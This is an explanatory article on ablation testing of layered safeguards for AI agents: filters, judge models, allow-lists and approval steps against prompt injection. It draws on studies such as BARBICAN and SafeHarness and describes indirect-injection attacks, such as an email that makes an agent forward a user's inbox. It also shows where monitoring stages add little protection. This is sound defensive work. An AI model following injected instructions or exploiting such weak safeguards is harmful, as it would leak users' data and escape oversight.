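# Ablation of safeguards in AI agent systems: finding which controls prevent an attack, which have no effect and which duplicate another

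## Safeguards in an agent system and the question ablation answers

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can send email, run code or read files without a person carrying out each step. Because an agent can do damage, developers usually protect it with several safeguards at once. A safeguard is any single control, from a sentence in the model's instructions to a person who has to click "approve". The stack is all the safeguards in one system, with their order and the rules that connect them. Security tests tend to give one figure for the whole stack, the share of attacks that got through. Ablation tests how the safeguards contribute to that figure. The experimenter disables or alters one or several safeguards at a time, repeats the same attacks and records which outcomes change.

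### The agent, and how an attacker reaches it

"Agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, uses the term for a system that uses external tools to do goal-directed tasks for a user. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may look up documents and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and its parameters. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result as text. The loop then repeats, with that text added to everything the model has already seen.

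The text that tools return is the weak point because it can contain anything, including a stranger's email, a web page or a comment in a code file, whereas the system prompt and the request come from people there is reason to trust. Developers can put markers between the parts, but the model still processes them as one sequence and can treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction from a trusted one. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the malicious instruction into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in content that the agent will read later while working for someone else. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions that make the user's email agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

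That attack works only if the agent reads mail from strangers, has access to the private inbox and can send messages out. Removing any one of these stops the theft but also makes the agent less useful.

### Kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards are trained into the model. Developers fine-tune models to prioritize security, and some train in an instruction hierarchy, under which the system prompt outranks anything that untrusted users or third parties write. This training cannot be turned off in a deployed system, so an experimenter has to substitute a different model to measure its effect. System-prompt rules are easier to add. The developer tells the model to treat the contents of emails as data, or marks outside text so that its origin is obvious. These rules work only if the model follows them, and the attacker is trying to steer that same model.

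Filters run outside the model. An input filter, which may be a list of patterns or a small trained classifier, examines text before the agent acts on it, and an output filter examines what the agent produces. A judge model is a language model whose separate job is to rule on suspicious text or proposed actions. Judges are slower and more expensive per decision, so designers often save them for doubtful cases. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, describe the usual arrangement: fixed rules handle the obvious cases, a layer that compares meanings catches reworded attacks, a neural or language-model arbitrator decides the borderline cases, and a fail-closed default blocks anything still undecided.

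All of these involve guesswork and can be wrong. Deterministic rules on tool calls avoid guesswork by checking only the action, however persuasive the text behind it was. A recipient allow-list, for instance, lets the agent send mail only to approved addresses. CaMeL, a more elaborate design discussed by the Frontier Model Forum, turns the user's command into code in a restricted language, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces its policies as the code runs. A sandbox confines the agent to certain files and network connections. It may do nothing to prevent the injection itself, in which case the model follows the planted instruction but cannot reach anything worth stealing.

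In most designs, the last safeguard is a person who confirms actions that are costly or hard to undo. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much human approval they require, from tools that only make recommendations to agents that plan and execute a whole task with little or no human intervention. People are known to click through approval steps without checking the action, and the Frontier Model Forum worries about an "illusion of oversight" in such cases.

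Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers and found no single strategy that did well on scalability, robustness to attack, overhead and coverage together. Stronger protection consistently used more time and tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge). These findings are reasons to combine safeguards and to find out which ones add enough protection to justify their overhead.

### Attack success, false alarms and ordinary work

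The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their harmful goal in a given configuration. If $C$ is the set of safeguards that are switched on, then

$$\text{ASR}(C) = \frac{\text{attacks that reach their goal under } C}{\text{attacks attempted under } C}$$

An attack succeeds only if the attacker reaches their goal. In the sandbox case above, the attacker fooled the model but stole nothing, so a scorer that counts fooled models will report a different success rate from one that counts stolen messages. If a safeguard flags an email but the agent still forwards the inbox, the attack has succeeded.

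A false alarm is the opposite mistake, where a safeguard treats harmless content or a legitimate action as an attack. Because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught attacks. If an inbox receives 1,000 harmless emails for every malicious one, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate holds up ten harmless emails for each attack it could catch.

Benign utility is how well the agent completes ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking it. Evaluations have to report it alongside the attack success rate, because an agent that does nothing never carries out an attack. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examines 110 attacks that succeeded against an undefended agent and failed once a safeguard was on. In 76 of them, the protected agent answered each step with a written plan and never called a tool, and the benchmark's scorer counted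 all 76 as thwarted attacks. Wang and colleagues report that many safeguards look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress outside content, but fail on tasks where the agent needs that content to decide what to do.

*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that checks whether outside content caused a tool call. Its ablation table shows why an ablation should measure benign utility as well as attack success. Four of the six configurations have an attack success rate of 0.00%, so that measure can't distinguish them, but their benign utility ranges from 61.76% to 70.59%. A fifth configuration, with a weaker setting, raises benign utility to 76.47% but lets 12.17% of attacks through.

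### Where ablation comes from

In biology, ablation is the removal or destruction of tissue to learn what it does. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Peter E., 2018) traces the practice back more than two hundred years, to early experiments on brains. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, applied the word to technical systems in a 1970s tutorial on speech recognition. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his reasoning: people can engineer every part of a system deliberately and still not know what each part contributes. The method requires a system that keeps running when a part is removed, and agents mostly meet this requirement. For example, an email agent can still handle email with its filter off.

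Machine-learning researchers now use "ablation" for almost any experiment that varies a design, including changes to training settings. Hütten and colleagues remark that many such studies serve to justify a new module after the fact, and the same may be true when developers ablate their own safeguards. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş coded 19 published designs for layered safeguards against prompt injection and found that 16 were tested by removing or isolating parts to measure their contribution.

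Removing parts one at a time cannot reveal that some parts compensate for each other. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows this in a very small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits with about 94.6% accuracy. Disabling one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Disabling another lowered it by only 1.4, which made that unit look like a candidate for removal. But disabling units in pairs lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate losses, because some units had been compensating for each other.

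### Load-bearing, redundant, without effect

The same thing can happen in a stack of safeguards, so we need separate terms for two reasons why removing a safeguard might change nothing. Suppose an attack reaches its goal when no safeguard is on. Let $y(C)$ be 1 if the attack reaches its goal when the set of safeguards $C$ is on, and 0 otherwise. Let $S$ be the full stack and $i$ the safeguard being tested.

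- $i$ is *load-bearing* if its removal, with everything else unchanged, lets the attack succeed: $y(S)=0$ and $y(S\setminus\{i\})=1$.
- $i$ is *redundant* if it would stop the attack alone, but its removal changes nothing because another safeguard also stops it: $y(\{i\})=0$ and $y(S)=y(S\setminus\{i\})=0$.
- $i$ is *without effect* if switching it on changes nothing in any configuration tested: $y(C\cup\{i\})=y(C)$ for every such $C$.

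Suppose an attack asks the agent to mail a contract to an outside address. An input filter would catch the wording, and an allow-list would refuse the address. If the experimenter starts with both on and removes the filter, the attack still fails because the allow-list blocks it. Removing a warning that has no effect would give the same result. The experimenter can tell the two apart by testing each with the allow-list off, since the filter alone stops the attack and the warning alone does not. A team that tests a safeguard only by removing it from the full stack could discard a working backup in the belief that it had no effect.

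These definitions do not cover every case. A judge that sees only what a filter forwards to it may stop no attacks alone but many when combined with the filter, so it does not meet the definition of redundant, but it is not useless either. A safeguard can also make the system less safe. The meaning of "removal" also depends on what someone decides should happen to the inputs that the missing safeguard would have handled.

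Security theatre is a control that someone presents as protection but that has no effect on any attack. The security technologist Bruce Schneier introduced the phrase in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003). In the passage, reprinted in the word-history entry *Security Theater*, he accepts that a countermeasure should give people a feeling of security as well as the reality, but objects that "some countermeasures provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) gives the example of the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with no bullets in their guns after the attacks of September 2001.

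Schneier (2007) argues in *In Praise of Security Theater* that theatre is not always a waste. His example is the electronic ankle bracelets that set off an alarm if a baby leaves a maternity ward. He puts the risk of abduction at 1 in 375,000 and concludes that the bracelets are there mainly to reassure mothers, which he considers worth the price. Ablation needs a narrower definition that leaves out feelings and motives. Under this definition, security theatre is a control that is presented as protection but changes no outcome in any configuration tested, even if it raises alerts. An approval prompt that every user clicks away would count as theatre, but the bracelet might not, since its alarm could stop a rare abduction attempt.

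The outcome measured in an ablation should also include performance on ordinary work. *AttriGuard* reports that removing the component that tolerates near-matches in its check left the attack success rate at 0.00% but lowered benign utility from 70.59% to 64.71%. The component is therefore worth keeping for its effect on utility, even though it adds no measurable security under this attack.

### A label belongs to one attack, one stack and one model

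A safeguard's label can change when the attack changes. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) starts from an undefended target and adds one family of safeguards at a time, scoring each version on five categories from a widely used list of security risks in language-model applications. The version designed to protect against all five categories combines both families and needs two further controls. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 14 generate their attacks by automated optimisation. Most evaluations of safeguards still rely on hand-written templates, so when they find a safeguard redundant, that finding applies only to template attacks.

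The rest of the stack matters both for the reason given in the contract example and because of the order of the stages. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş argue that a stage in a layered system is better understood as a position than as an independent module, since earlier stages determine its input and a later policy determines what effect its verdict can have. The same judge may serve a different function if it is moved elsewhere in the stack.

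Changing the model behind the agents can reverse a safeguard's measured effect. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as operators in safety-critical control rooms, and compares attack success with a full set of guardrail layers on and off while everything else stays fixed. The guardrails cut attack success by 16.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper suggests that the guardrails work only when agents phrase their actions in a form the classifier can recognise, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less often. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not test it. The logs also show that an agent with the power to veto requests approved many on one model that it had refused on the other, so results depend on the model inside a safeguard as well as the model it protects.

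### An email agent with four safeguards

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. An email agent faces 100 indirect prompt injections, numbered 1 to 100, all of which succeed when there are no safeguards. Some try to make the agent send messages to outsiders, while others try to make it do harm inside the mailbox, which a rule about recipients would not stop. The developer has installed four safeguards.

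| Safeguard | What it does | Attacks it stops |
|---|---|---|
| F, filter | Examines incoming text for planted instructions | 1 to 70 |
| J, judge | Gives a second model's verdict on whether an attack is under way | 11 to 80 |
| L, recipient allow-list | Refuses to send mail to unapproved addresses | 71 to 95 |
| W, warning banner | Shows the user an alert | None, though it raises an alert on 90 |

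The last column shows what each safeguard stops when it is the only one on. This basic version assumes that every safeguard examines every attack, that none depends on another's verdict, and that a repeated attack always ends the same way. These assumptions don't hold in real stacks. With F, J, L and W all on, the stack stops 95 attacks and attacks 96 to 100 get through, so the attack success rate is 5%.

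## Four ways to disable or alter a safeguard

In the email example, every safeguard examined every message. Suppose the developer now wants to run the judge less often, so the filter blocks obvious attacks, lets obviously harmless mail through and forwards only the doubtful messages to the judge. The judge is then a routed stage, a safeguard that receives only the inputs that earlier safeguards forward to it. If an experimenter switches the judge off, the filter still forwards the doubtful messages, so the experimenter must decide what happens to them.

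Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion, Substitution, Repair and Transplant*, separate four operations that researchers tend to lump together as ablation:

- *Deletion* switches the safeguard off, so that its inputs go somewhere else. It tests how the system behaves without the safeguard.
- *Constant substitution* leaves the safeguard in place and fixes its verdict to always "malicious" or always "benign". It tests how much the verdicts matter.
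- *Repair* corrects a fault in the safeguard. It tests whether the system improves when the safeguard does.
- *Transplant* puts a stronger classifier in the same position. It tests whether a better safeguard would help there.

### Where the inputs go after a deletion

Deleting the judge can mean three different things, depending on what happens to the doubtful messages it would have reviewed. If the email agent fails open, it receives all of them, and the experimenter credits the judge with preventing every attack that now succeeds. If the agent fails closed, it receives none of them. No extra attack succeeds, so the judge seems to add no security, although benign utility may fall because harmless messages are withheld too. The developer could also send the doubtful messages to a fallback, such as a stricter rule or a person, in which case the experiment compares the judge with the fallback.

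Any of these could be the right experiment for a developer who is about to remove the judge, provided the test handles messages as the new system would. But the result doesn't measure the value of the judge's decisions, because deleting the judge also removes the routing that selected messages for it and changes which rule then applies to those messages.

Some safeguards avoid this ambiguity. An output filter at the end of a stack checks each answer just before it is sent, so if the filter is removed, the answer is sent without that check. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ablation of this kind. The system leaked nothing in 5,000 attacks with all its safeguards on, but 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak when only the output filter was removed.

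*ADR* (2026) describes a detection system for company AI agents, deployed at Uber. A cheap triage model closes the sessions that look clearly benign and forwards the rest to a slower reasoning agent. In the ablation without triage, every session goes to the reasoning agent. Recall, the share of attacks detected, rises from 0.667 to 0.805, but false alarms rise from zero to two, cost per task by 29% and delay by 52%. The benchmark has 42 attacks, but the precision and recall reported without triage fit 33 detections out of 41, so the two runs may not have scored the same set.

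The triage model can only close a session or forward it, so deleting the model and forwarding every session has the same effect on detection as fixing its verdict to "suspicious". Deletion and constant substitution therefore differ here only in the compute used to run the triage model. A reader can work this out only because *ADR* states where sessions go once the triage model is removed.

### Fixing the verdict

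In constant substitution, the safeguard still receives its usual inputs, but the experimenter replaces its verdict with a fixed one. The routing, the thresholds and the later rules stay the same. The experimenter needs to test both constants, because always returning "malicious" shows what the stack loses, if anything, when the safeguard clears no inputs, and always returning "benign" shows what happens when it flags none. A developer can automate the check for whether either constant changes an outcome. If neither does, the safeguard's verdicts had no influence on that set of inputs.

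Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, ran into a similar problem. They often measure the importance of a component inside a network by overwriting its value with zero and recording how much the network's performance drops. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that this drop has two causes. Overwriting removes information that later parts of the network need, but it can also insert a value that those parts misread as information about a different input. They call the second effect "spoofing". Their remedy is to overwrite the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

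$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a),\,\mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the network's normal output on input $X$, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a)$ is its output with component $\mathcal{A}$ fixed at the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement that ignores the input can change the output less on average than the best constant. A replacement drawn at random is a mixture of constants, so its average $\mathcal{L}$ can't be lower than that of the best constant in it.

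Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage that replacing it with zero did, so most of the importance measured by zeroing was spoofing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later included optimal ablation among its methods for finding the parts of a network that perform a task.

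The search is much shorter for a safeguard with two possible verdicts, since there are only two constants to try. The better constant is the fair baseline for a safeguard that reads its inputs. The analogy is loose in one respect, because fail-open deletion moves inputs from one rule to another rather than feeding a strange value into a network. The change of rule can have a larger effect than the loss of the verdict.

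Substitution can have side effects too. In one run on their gateway, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş forced a late checking step to block every request it received. The gateway had an undocumented rule that tightened its thresholds for any user with too many refused requests. The benchmark sends every prompt as the same user, so the forced blocks triggered this rule before the first measured prompt and left it on for the whole run. As a result, 13,934 of 25,000 decisions differed from the normal run, because of both the step itself and everything that depended on its output. An experimenter should therefore check whether a fixed verdict changes what the safeguard receives later.

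### Repair and transplant

Constants show how much a safeguard's current verdicts matter. Repair and transplant test whether better verdicts would matter more. Repair tests this directly, but the safeguard must be broken in a way someone can fix. Transplant requires only a suitable replacement. The experimenter should first confirm that, on the inputs the stage actually receives, the replacement separates attacks from harmless inputs better than the original does. Otherwise, a null result could just mean that the replacement was no better.

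The usual measure of this ability is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to score harmless inputs higher than attacks.

### How much a routed stage can change

A routed stage may be able to affect very few outcomes, however good it is, because designers often don't trust a single model to clear a suspicious input. They let a "malicious" verdict block the input, but accept a "benign" verdict only if some further condition also holds. The admissible set consists of the forwarded inputs that a "benign" verdict can release.

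Let $B$ be the inputs forwarded to the stage, and let $A \subseteq B$ be the admissible set. For a given way of assigning verdicts $v$, the stack releases

$$R_v = \{x \in A : v(x) = \text{benign}\}$$

and blocks everything else in $B$. If an input lies outside $A$, the stack blocks it under either verdict. Replacing the verdicts $v$ with any other verdicts $v'$ can therefore change outcomes only inside $A$, so the number of changed decisions is at most $|A|$.

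Now compare the stage with a one-line program that always returns "malicious". That program releases nothing. The real stage adds a correct decision each time it releases a harmless input and loses one each time it releases an attack. Its net gain is

$$G(v) = |R_v \cap \text{benign}| - |R_v \cap \text{attacks}| \;\le\; |A \cap \text{benign}|$$

So the stage can add correct decisions only on the harmless inputs in the admissible set. If there are none, it can at best match the one-line program. The bound limits only the gain, so the stage can still do worse than the program by releasing attacks.

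The derivation assumes that the verdicts don't affect which inputs arrive or which of them are admissible. The run with the forced blocks broke this assumption. When the release rule is unknown, a weaker bound requires only the share $p$ of attacks in the forwarded traffic. The gain can't exceed $(1-p)|B|$, the number of harmless inputs that reach the stage.

Suppose the email agent's filter forwards 100 messages to the judge, of which 95 are attacks and 5 are harmless. The release rule admits 10 of the 100, all of them attacks. No later safeguard checks what is released.

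| Treatment of the 100 messages | Attacks stopped | Harmless messages released |
|---|---|---|
| Always "malicious" | 95 | 0 |
| Perfect judge | 95 | 0 |
| Always "benign" | 85 | 0 |
| Deletion, fail-closed | 95 | 0 |
| Deletion, fail-open | 0 | 5 |

The perfect judge recognises the five harmless messages, but the release rule holds them anyway, so the judge does no better than one that always answers "malicious". Yet measured by fail-open deletion, the judge stops 95 attacks, or fewer if a later safeguard catches some of those released. A developer who saw only that number might pay for a better judge instead of fixing the release rule. If the rule also allowed the five harmless messages through, a perfect judge would release them and make five more correct decisions.

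When every forwarded input is admissible, fail-open deletion releases exactly the same inputs as always returning "benign", so the two experiments have the same result. This again assumes that no later safeguard treats the inputs differently in the two experiments. The results differ when deletion can release many more inputs than a "benign" verdict can.

### The BARBICAN experiment

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran all four operations on BARBICAN, a gateway built in their own research group. It sits between a language model and its tools and checks requests sent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for connecting the two. It has the usual layers: fixed rules, then a semantic stage, then an arbitration stage in which a small neural classifier handles inputs with middling scores. The gateway blocks any forwarded input that remains unresolved, except for a few with weak evidence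 against them.

The benchmark contains 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. In the normal run, the gateway detected 80.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4.16% of the harmless prompts. Repeated runs on the same machine gave identical decisions, so small differences between configurations are not due to random variation.

The gateway forwarded 7,453 prompts to the arbitration stage, and 96.82% of them were attacks, compared with 30.11% of the prompts it did not forward. The classifier at this stage was supposed to receive doubtful cases, but the earlier stages sent it almost only attacks. Only 237 of the forwarded prompts were harmless, so a classifier could make at most 237 more correct decisions than a rule that labels every prompt malicious.

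The admissible set, meaning the prompts the gateway releases when the classifier's verdict is fixed at "benign", gives a tighter limit on how much a classifier can help. It contained 152 of the 7,453 forwarded prompts. All 152 were attacks, so on this benchmark no classifier in that position could do better than one that always returns "malicious".

The switch that deletes the arbitration stage makes the gateway fail open, which changed 674 decisions. All but one of these were attacks that the gateway had been blocking, so the stage would appear in a conventional ablation table as a major source of detections. A deletion that made the gateway fail closed would instead block every forwarded prompt. This has the same result as making the stage always answer "malicious", which changed only 12 decisions, all of them attacks that the gateway normally releases.

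The next table compares what happened to the forwarded prompts under each operation. All the released prompts were attacks, except for one harmless prompt released by the fail-open deletion.

| Arbitration stage | Forwarded prompts released | Decisions changed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 12 | – | 80.67% |
| Always "malicious" | 0 | 12 | 80.77% |
| Always "benign" | 152 | 140 | 79.55% |
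| Repaired classifier | 53 | 55 | 80.34% |
| Transplanted Prompt Guard 2 | 4 | 16 | 80.74% |
| Deletion, fail-open | 686 | 674 | 75.29% |

The original classifier was broken because a wrong setting in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into units for the model, had filled its input with markers for unknown words. The classifier's AUC over the whole benchmark was 0.392, worse than guessing. The gateway's overall scores hadn't revealed the fault, because the classifier had so little influence on them.

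Fixing the tokenizer raised the AUC to 0.855, but the gateway then detected slightly fewer attacks. The repaired classifier labelled 2,747 forwarded prompts "benign", up from 1,342. Almost all the forwarded prompts were attacks, so even a decent classifier would be wrong about most of the prompts it labelled "benign", and this one was wrong about 93.3% of them. The gateway still blocked most of these mislabelled attacks, but 53 got through, up from 12. It also still blocked the harmless prompts that the classifier now labelled correctly.

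Because the repaired classifier was arguably still mediocre, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş put Prompt Guard 2, a public prompt-injection classifier, into the arbitration stage. On the forwarded prompts it reached an AUC of 0.916, against 0.368 for the original. It correctly labelled 202 harmless prompts as benign, but the gateway released none of them. In total, the swap changed only 16 decisions, about as many as replacing the classifier with a constant "malicious" label.

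The same classifier had far more influence in the semantic stage, where its scores help decide which prompts to forward or let through. It changed 1,015 decisions there, raising detection to 81.31% and lowering the false alarm rate to 3.69%. The gain was larger on a separate set of prompts drawn from the original public collections, where detection rose from 31.2% to 45.4%. Prompt Guard 2 on its own detected 78.2% of those attacks at about the same false alarm rate, so the gateway was still not using much of the classifier's ability.

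With Prompt Guard 2 already in the semantic stage, adding it to the arbitration stage too changed another 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse. The new semantic scores had made many more prompts admissible, so the arbitrator's mistaken "benign" verdicts now released attacks. The admissible set depends on the surrounding stack, so an experimenter has to measure it again after changing an earlier stage.

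A stage can have no effect even when many of the prompts it receives are harmless. On the separate set, only 43.65% of the forwarded prompts in the main comparison were attacks. The transplanted classifier correctly labelled 114 of the harmless ones as benign, but the gateway still blocked all 114. Recording which inputs a "benign" verdict can release shows that a better arbitrator couldn't help, although the class balance alone would have suggested that it could.

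The size of the gap between deletion and substitution also depends on a scoring choice. BARBICAN has a state called "allow_limited" for inputs with weak evidence against them. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş count these requests as allowed because they found no restriction attached to the state in the code, and the requests go ahead as usual. If a deployment blocked them instead, the fail-open deletion would change no decisions rather than 674. The conclusion that the classifier's quality hardly matters holds under either scoring choice.

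Generalising from BARBICAN requires caution. Its developers also tested it and chose which experiments to run. They report results unfavourable to their system and have released records from which others can recompute the results tables, but they are withholding the source code and the benchmark texts until a thesis is finished. About 82% of the prompts came from the project's own generator. Attacks and harmless prompts also look so different that the first word alone is enough to classify 96.7% of the benchmark correctly.

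The experiment also only classified prompts and never ran an agent on a task. A released attack might still have failed to reach its goal, so the 674 decisions don't measure a change in attack success rate. The bound doesn't depend on the experiment, because it follows from the routing and release rules, but it isn't known how often real agent stacks have such small admissible sets.

### Where deletion and substitution agree

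In a public cascade that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also examined, the forwarded traffic is balanced between attacks and harmless inputs, and deletion and substitution roughly agree. Deletion therefore does not always exaggerate a stage's effect. With balanced traffic, the stage has both harmless inputs to clear and attacks to stop, so it makes many errors if it always gives the same verdict, whichever verdict that is. If "benign" verdicts also take effect, switching the stage off does much the same as having it clear everything.

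Deletion gives a sensible answer for one step in BARBICAN itself. After the gateway has decided to allow a request, a late check can still block it because of warning signs from earlier stages. The check receives 15,605 requests, of which only 22.75% are attacks, and blocks 1,221 of them. Switching it off loses 1,146 detections and removes 75 false alarms. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş calculated that blocking 1,221 of these requests at random would catch only about 278 attacks, so the detections lost on deletion do depend on which requests the check blocks.

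That check doesn't appear in the gateway's design documents, although deleting it loses more detections than deleting any of the named stages tested. An ablation that followed the official diagram would have missed it. Switching off another component, which the documents describe as an adaptive calibrator, also had a large effect and reduced detections by 815. However, the recorded thresholds showed that it hardly adapted and mostly switched between two fixed values. Deletion measured the component's effect correctly, even though its name was misleading about how it worked.

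The effect of removing a safeguard is easier to measure in stacks without routing. In LLM Guard, an open-source collection of scanners, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that removing the prompt-injection scanner cut detection from 57.9% to 26.6% on a separate set of prompts. The other scanners examine the same inputs whether or not this one is on, so the 31.3-point drop is the share of attacks that only this scanner catches. Measuring the overlap between scanners requires switching off several of them together.

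### Ablations of published designs

Most published ablations of layered safeguards don't give enough information to interpret them. The 19 designs that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed were usually ablated by removing or isolating parts. None fixes a safeguard's verdict to a constant, and only *ADR* states where the inputs go after a deletion. The other ablation figures can still be correct, and plain deletion may be enough for a design with no routed stages. But for a routed stage, a reader can't tell how much of the figure comes from the safeguard's decisions and how much from a change in what happens to its inputs.

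The same researchers had made this omission themselves. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited CASCADE, their earlier gateway, which consults a local language model on 32.6% of requests at about 2.5 seconds each. The model turned 1,492 referrals for review into denials. It seems to have made a large contribution if only a denial counts as stopping an attack, but it changed no outcome if a referral counts too. However, 92.94% of the inputs it saw were attacks, so always answering "malicious" would have been about as accurate. On the 136 inputs where the two differed, the model was right on 66 and the constant answer on 70. The model may still be worth keeping because it shortens the queue for human reviewers, a benefit that a detection score doesn't measure.

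*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-layer security design for agents in which deleting one step can also disable others that depend on it. The first layer strips hidden characters from incoming text and then searches it for known attack patterns. By default, only text that matches a pattern goes to a language model, which tries to remove the planted instructions and keep the factual content. A match also marks the text as untrusted, which makes a later layer examine the agent's next action more closely.

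If an experimenter deletes the pattern search, the language model receives no text to check. Text that would have matched a pattern also goes unmarked, so the later layer may examine it less closely. The experimenter would then wrongly attribute the combined effect of all three safeguards to the pattern search. Deleting only the language model can leave the mark and the closer examination in place, but the experimenter must still decide whether flagged text reaches the agent unchanged or is withheld. SafeHarness has an optional setting that sends every input to the language model, and comparing it with the default would show the effect of sending only flagged text.

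Lin and colleagues' main results compare whole systems. For a standard agent loop running on DeepSeek-Chat, the attack success rate was 49.20% without protection, 38.70% with a safety policy in the system prompt and 26.40% with SafeHarness. In these tests, an agent called tools in a simulated environment, which is closer to real use than BARBICAN's classified prompts. The results support the claim that the full design stops more attacks than a system-prompt rule, but they can't show whether the language model in the first layer contributes, or whether a constant verdict in its place would have done as well.

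## Which combinations of safeguards to test

Each safeguard can be on or off, so a stack of $k$ safeguards has $2^k$ possible configurations. The email agent has four safeguards and therefore 16 configurations. Switching its warning banner W on or off never changes the result, so the table covers all 16 in eight rows. In the table, $v(C)$ is the number of attacks, out of 100, that the set of safeguards $C$ stops.

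| Safeguards on, with or without W | Attacks stopped, $v(C)$ | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| F | 70 | 30 |
| J | 70 | 30 |
| L | 25 | 75 |
| F and J | 80 | 20 |
| F and L | 95 | 5 |
| J and L | 85 | 15 |
| F, J and L | 95 | 5 |

These numbers can be calculated from the list of attacks each safeguard stops, because the example assumes the safeguards don't affect each other. In a real stack, the experimenter has to run each configuration, and most researchers run only a few. Of the 19 published designs that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş coded, nine test safeguards alone, four add them in a fixed order and three remove them, with one design counted twice. Only one tests every combination. The remaining three don't measure individual contributions.

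### Each safeguard alone, or each one removed

Tested alone, F stops 70 attacks, J stops 70 and L stops 25. These add up to 165, but the full stack stops only 95, because many attacks are stopped by two safeguards and so counted twice. Testing a safeguard alone shows how many attacks it can stop, but not how many more would succeed if it were removed from the stack.

The leave-one-out effect measures that loss. If $S$ is the full stack, the effect of safeguard $i$ is

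$$\text{LOO}_i = v(S) - v(S\setminus\{i\})$$

Removing F lets 10 attacks through, removing J lets none through and removing L lets 15 through. These add up to only 25 of the 95 stopped attacks. Two safeguards stop each of the other 70 (attacks 11 to 80), so removing one safeguard at a time doesn't show which ones stop them. Removing F and J together lets 70 attacks through, compared with the 10 expected from adding their separate effects.

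J and W both have a leave-one-out effect of zero, so the experimenter also needs to test each safeguard alone to distinguish J from W. For $k$ safeguards, the leave-one-out and single-safeguard tests, plus the full stack and the unprotected agent, take $2k+2$ configurations, or 10 for the email agent. The results would show that other safeguards cover everything J stops, but not which safeguards do so.

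Some evaluations don't test what happens when one safeguard is removed from the full set. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tests four safeguards for multi-agent systems individually and then together. With all four on, the share of successful injections falls from 31.2% to 4.2%. This is good evidence that the combination works, but it doesn't show whether three of the four would have done as well.

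### When two safeguards would each have been enough

Removing one safeguard to see whether the outcome changes is similar to the "but for" test of causation, in which lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned if only one of the fires had been absent, so by this test neither fire caused the damage.

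Similarly, F and J each stop attacks 11 to 70 on their own, so these attacks still fail if only one of the two is removed.

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) found the same pattern in a working agent. The agent keeps notes containing login details for several apps, and in some tasks one note holds another user's working login. Nobody attacks the agent, but it may use the wrong account. Four written rules are meant to prevent this, and Liu and Long measured misuse under all 16 subsets of the rules. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of the rules each kept misuse at or below 5% on their own. One puts the owner's name on every note, and the other makes the agent check a noted login against the user's own.

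So and colleagues then compared the agent's behaviour on the same tasks before and after deleting a rule. The deletion caused new misuse in 1.6% of tasks when the remaining rules still kept misuse within the 5% limit, and in 42.2% when they did not. Testing only four of the trap tasks would detect a deletion that kept misuse within the limit about 6% of the time.

Removing one safeguard at a time works much better when the safeguards don't overlap. In a variant of the group's second test environment, a simulated operations service, exactly one rule blocked each trap, so an audit could detect when a rule was missing. With 120 runs per set of rules, the audit rejected all 23 deletions that a check on task success alone had accepted.

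### An output filter and five other safeguards

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tests six safeguards on a chatbot whose system prompt contains three secrets. The experimenters ran the chatbot with no safeguards, with each safeguard alone, with all six together and with all except the output filter. The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any response containing text copied from the system prompt. The other five safeguards either give the model security instructions or screen the user's input.
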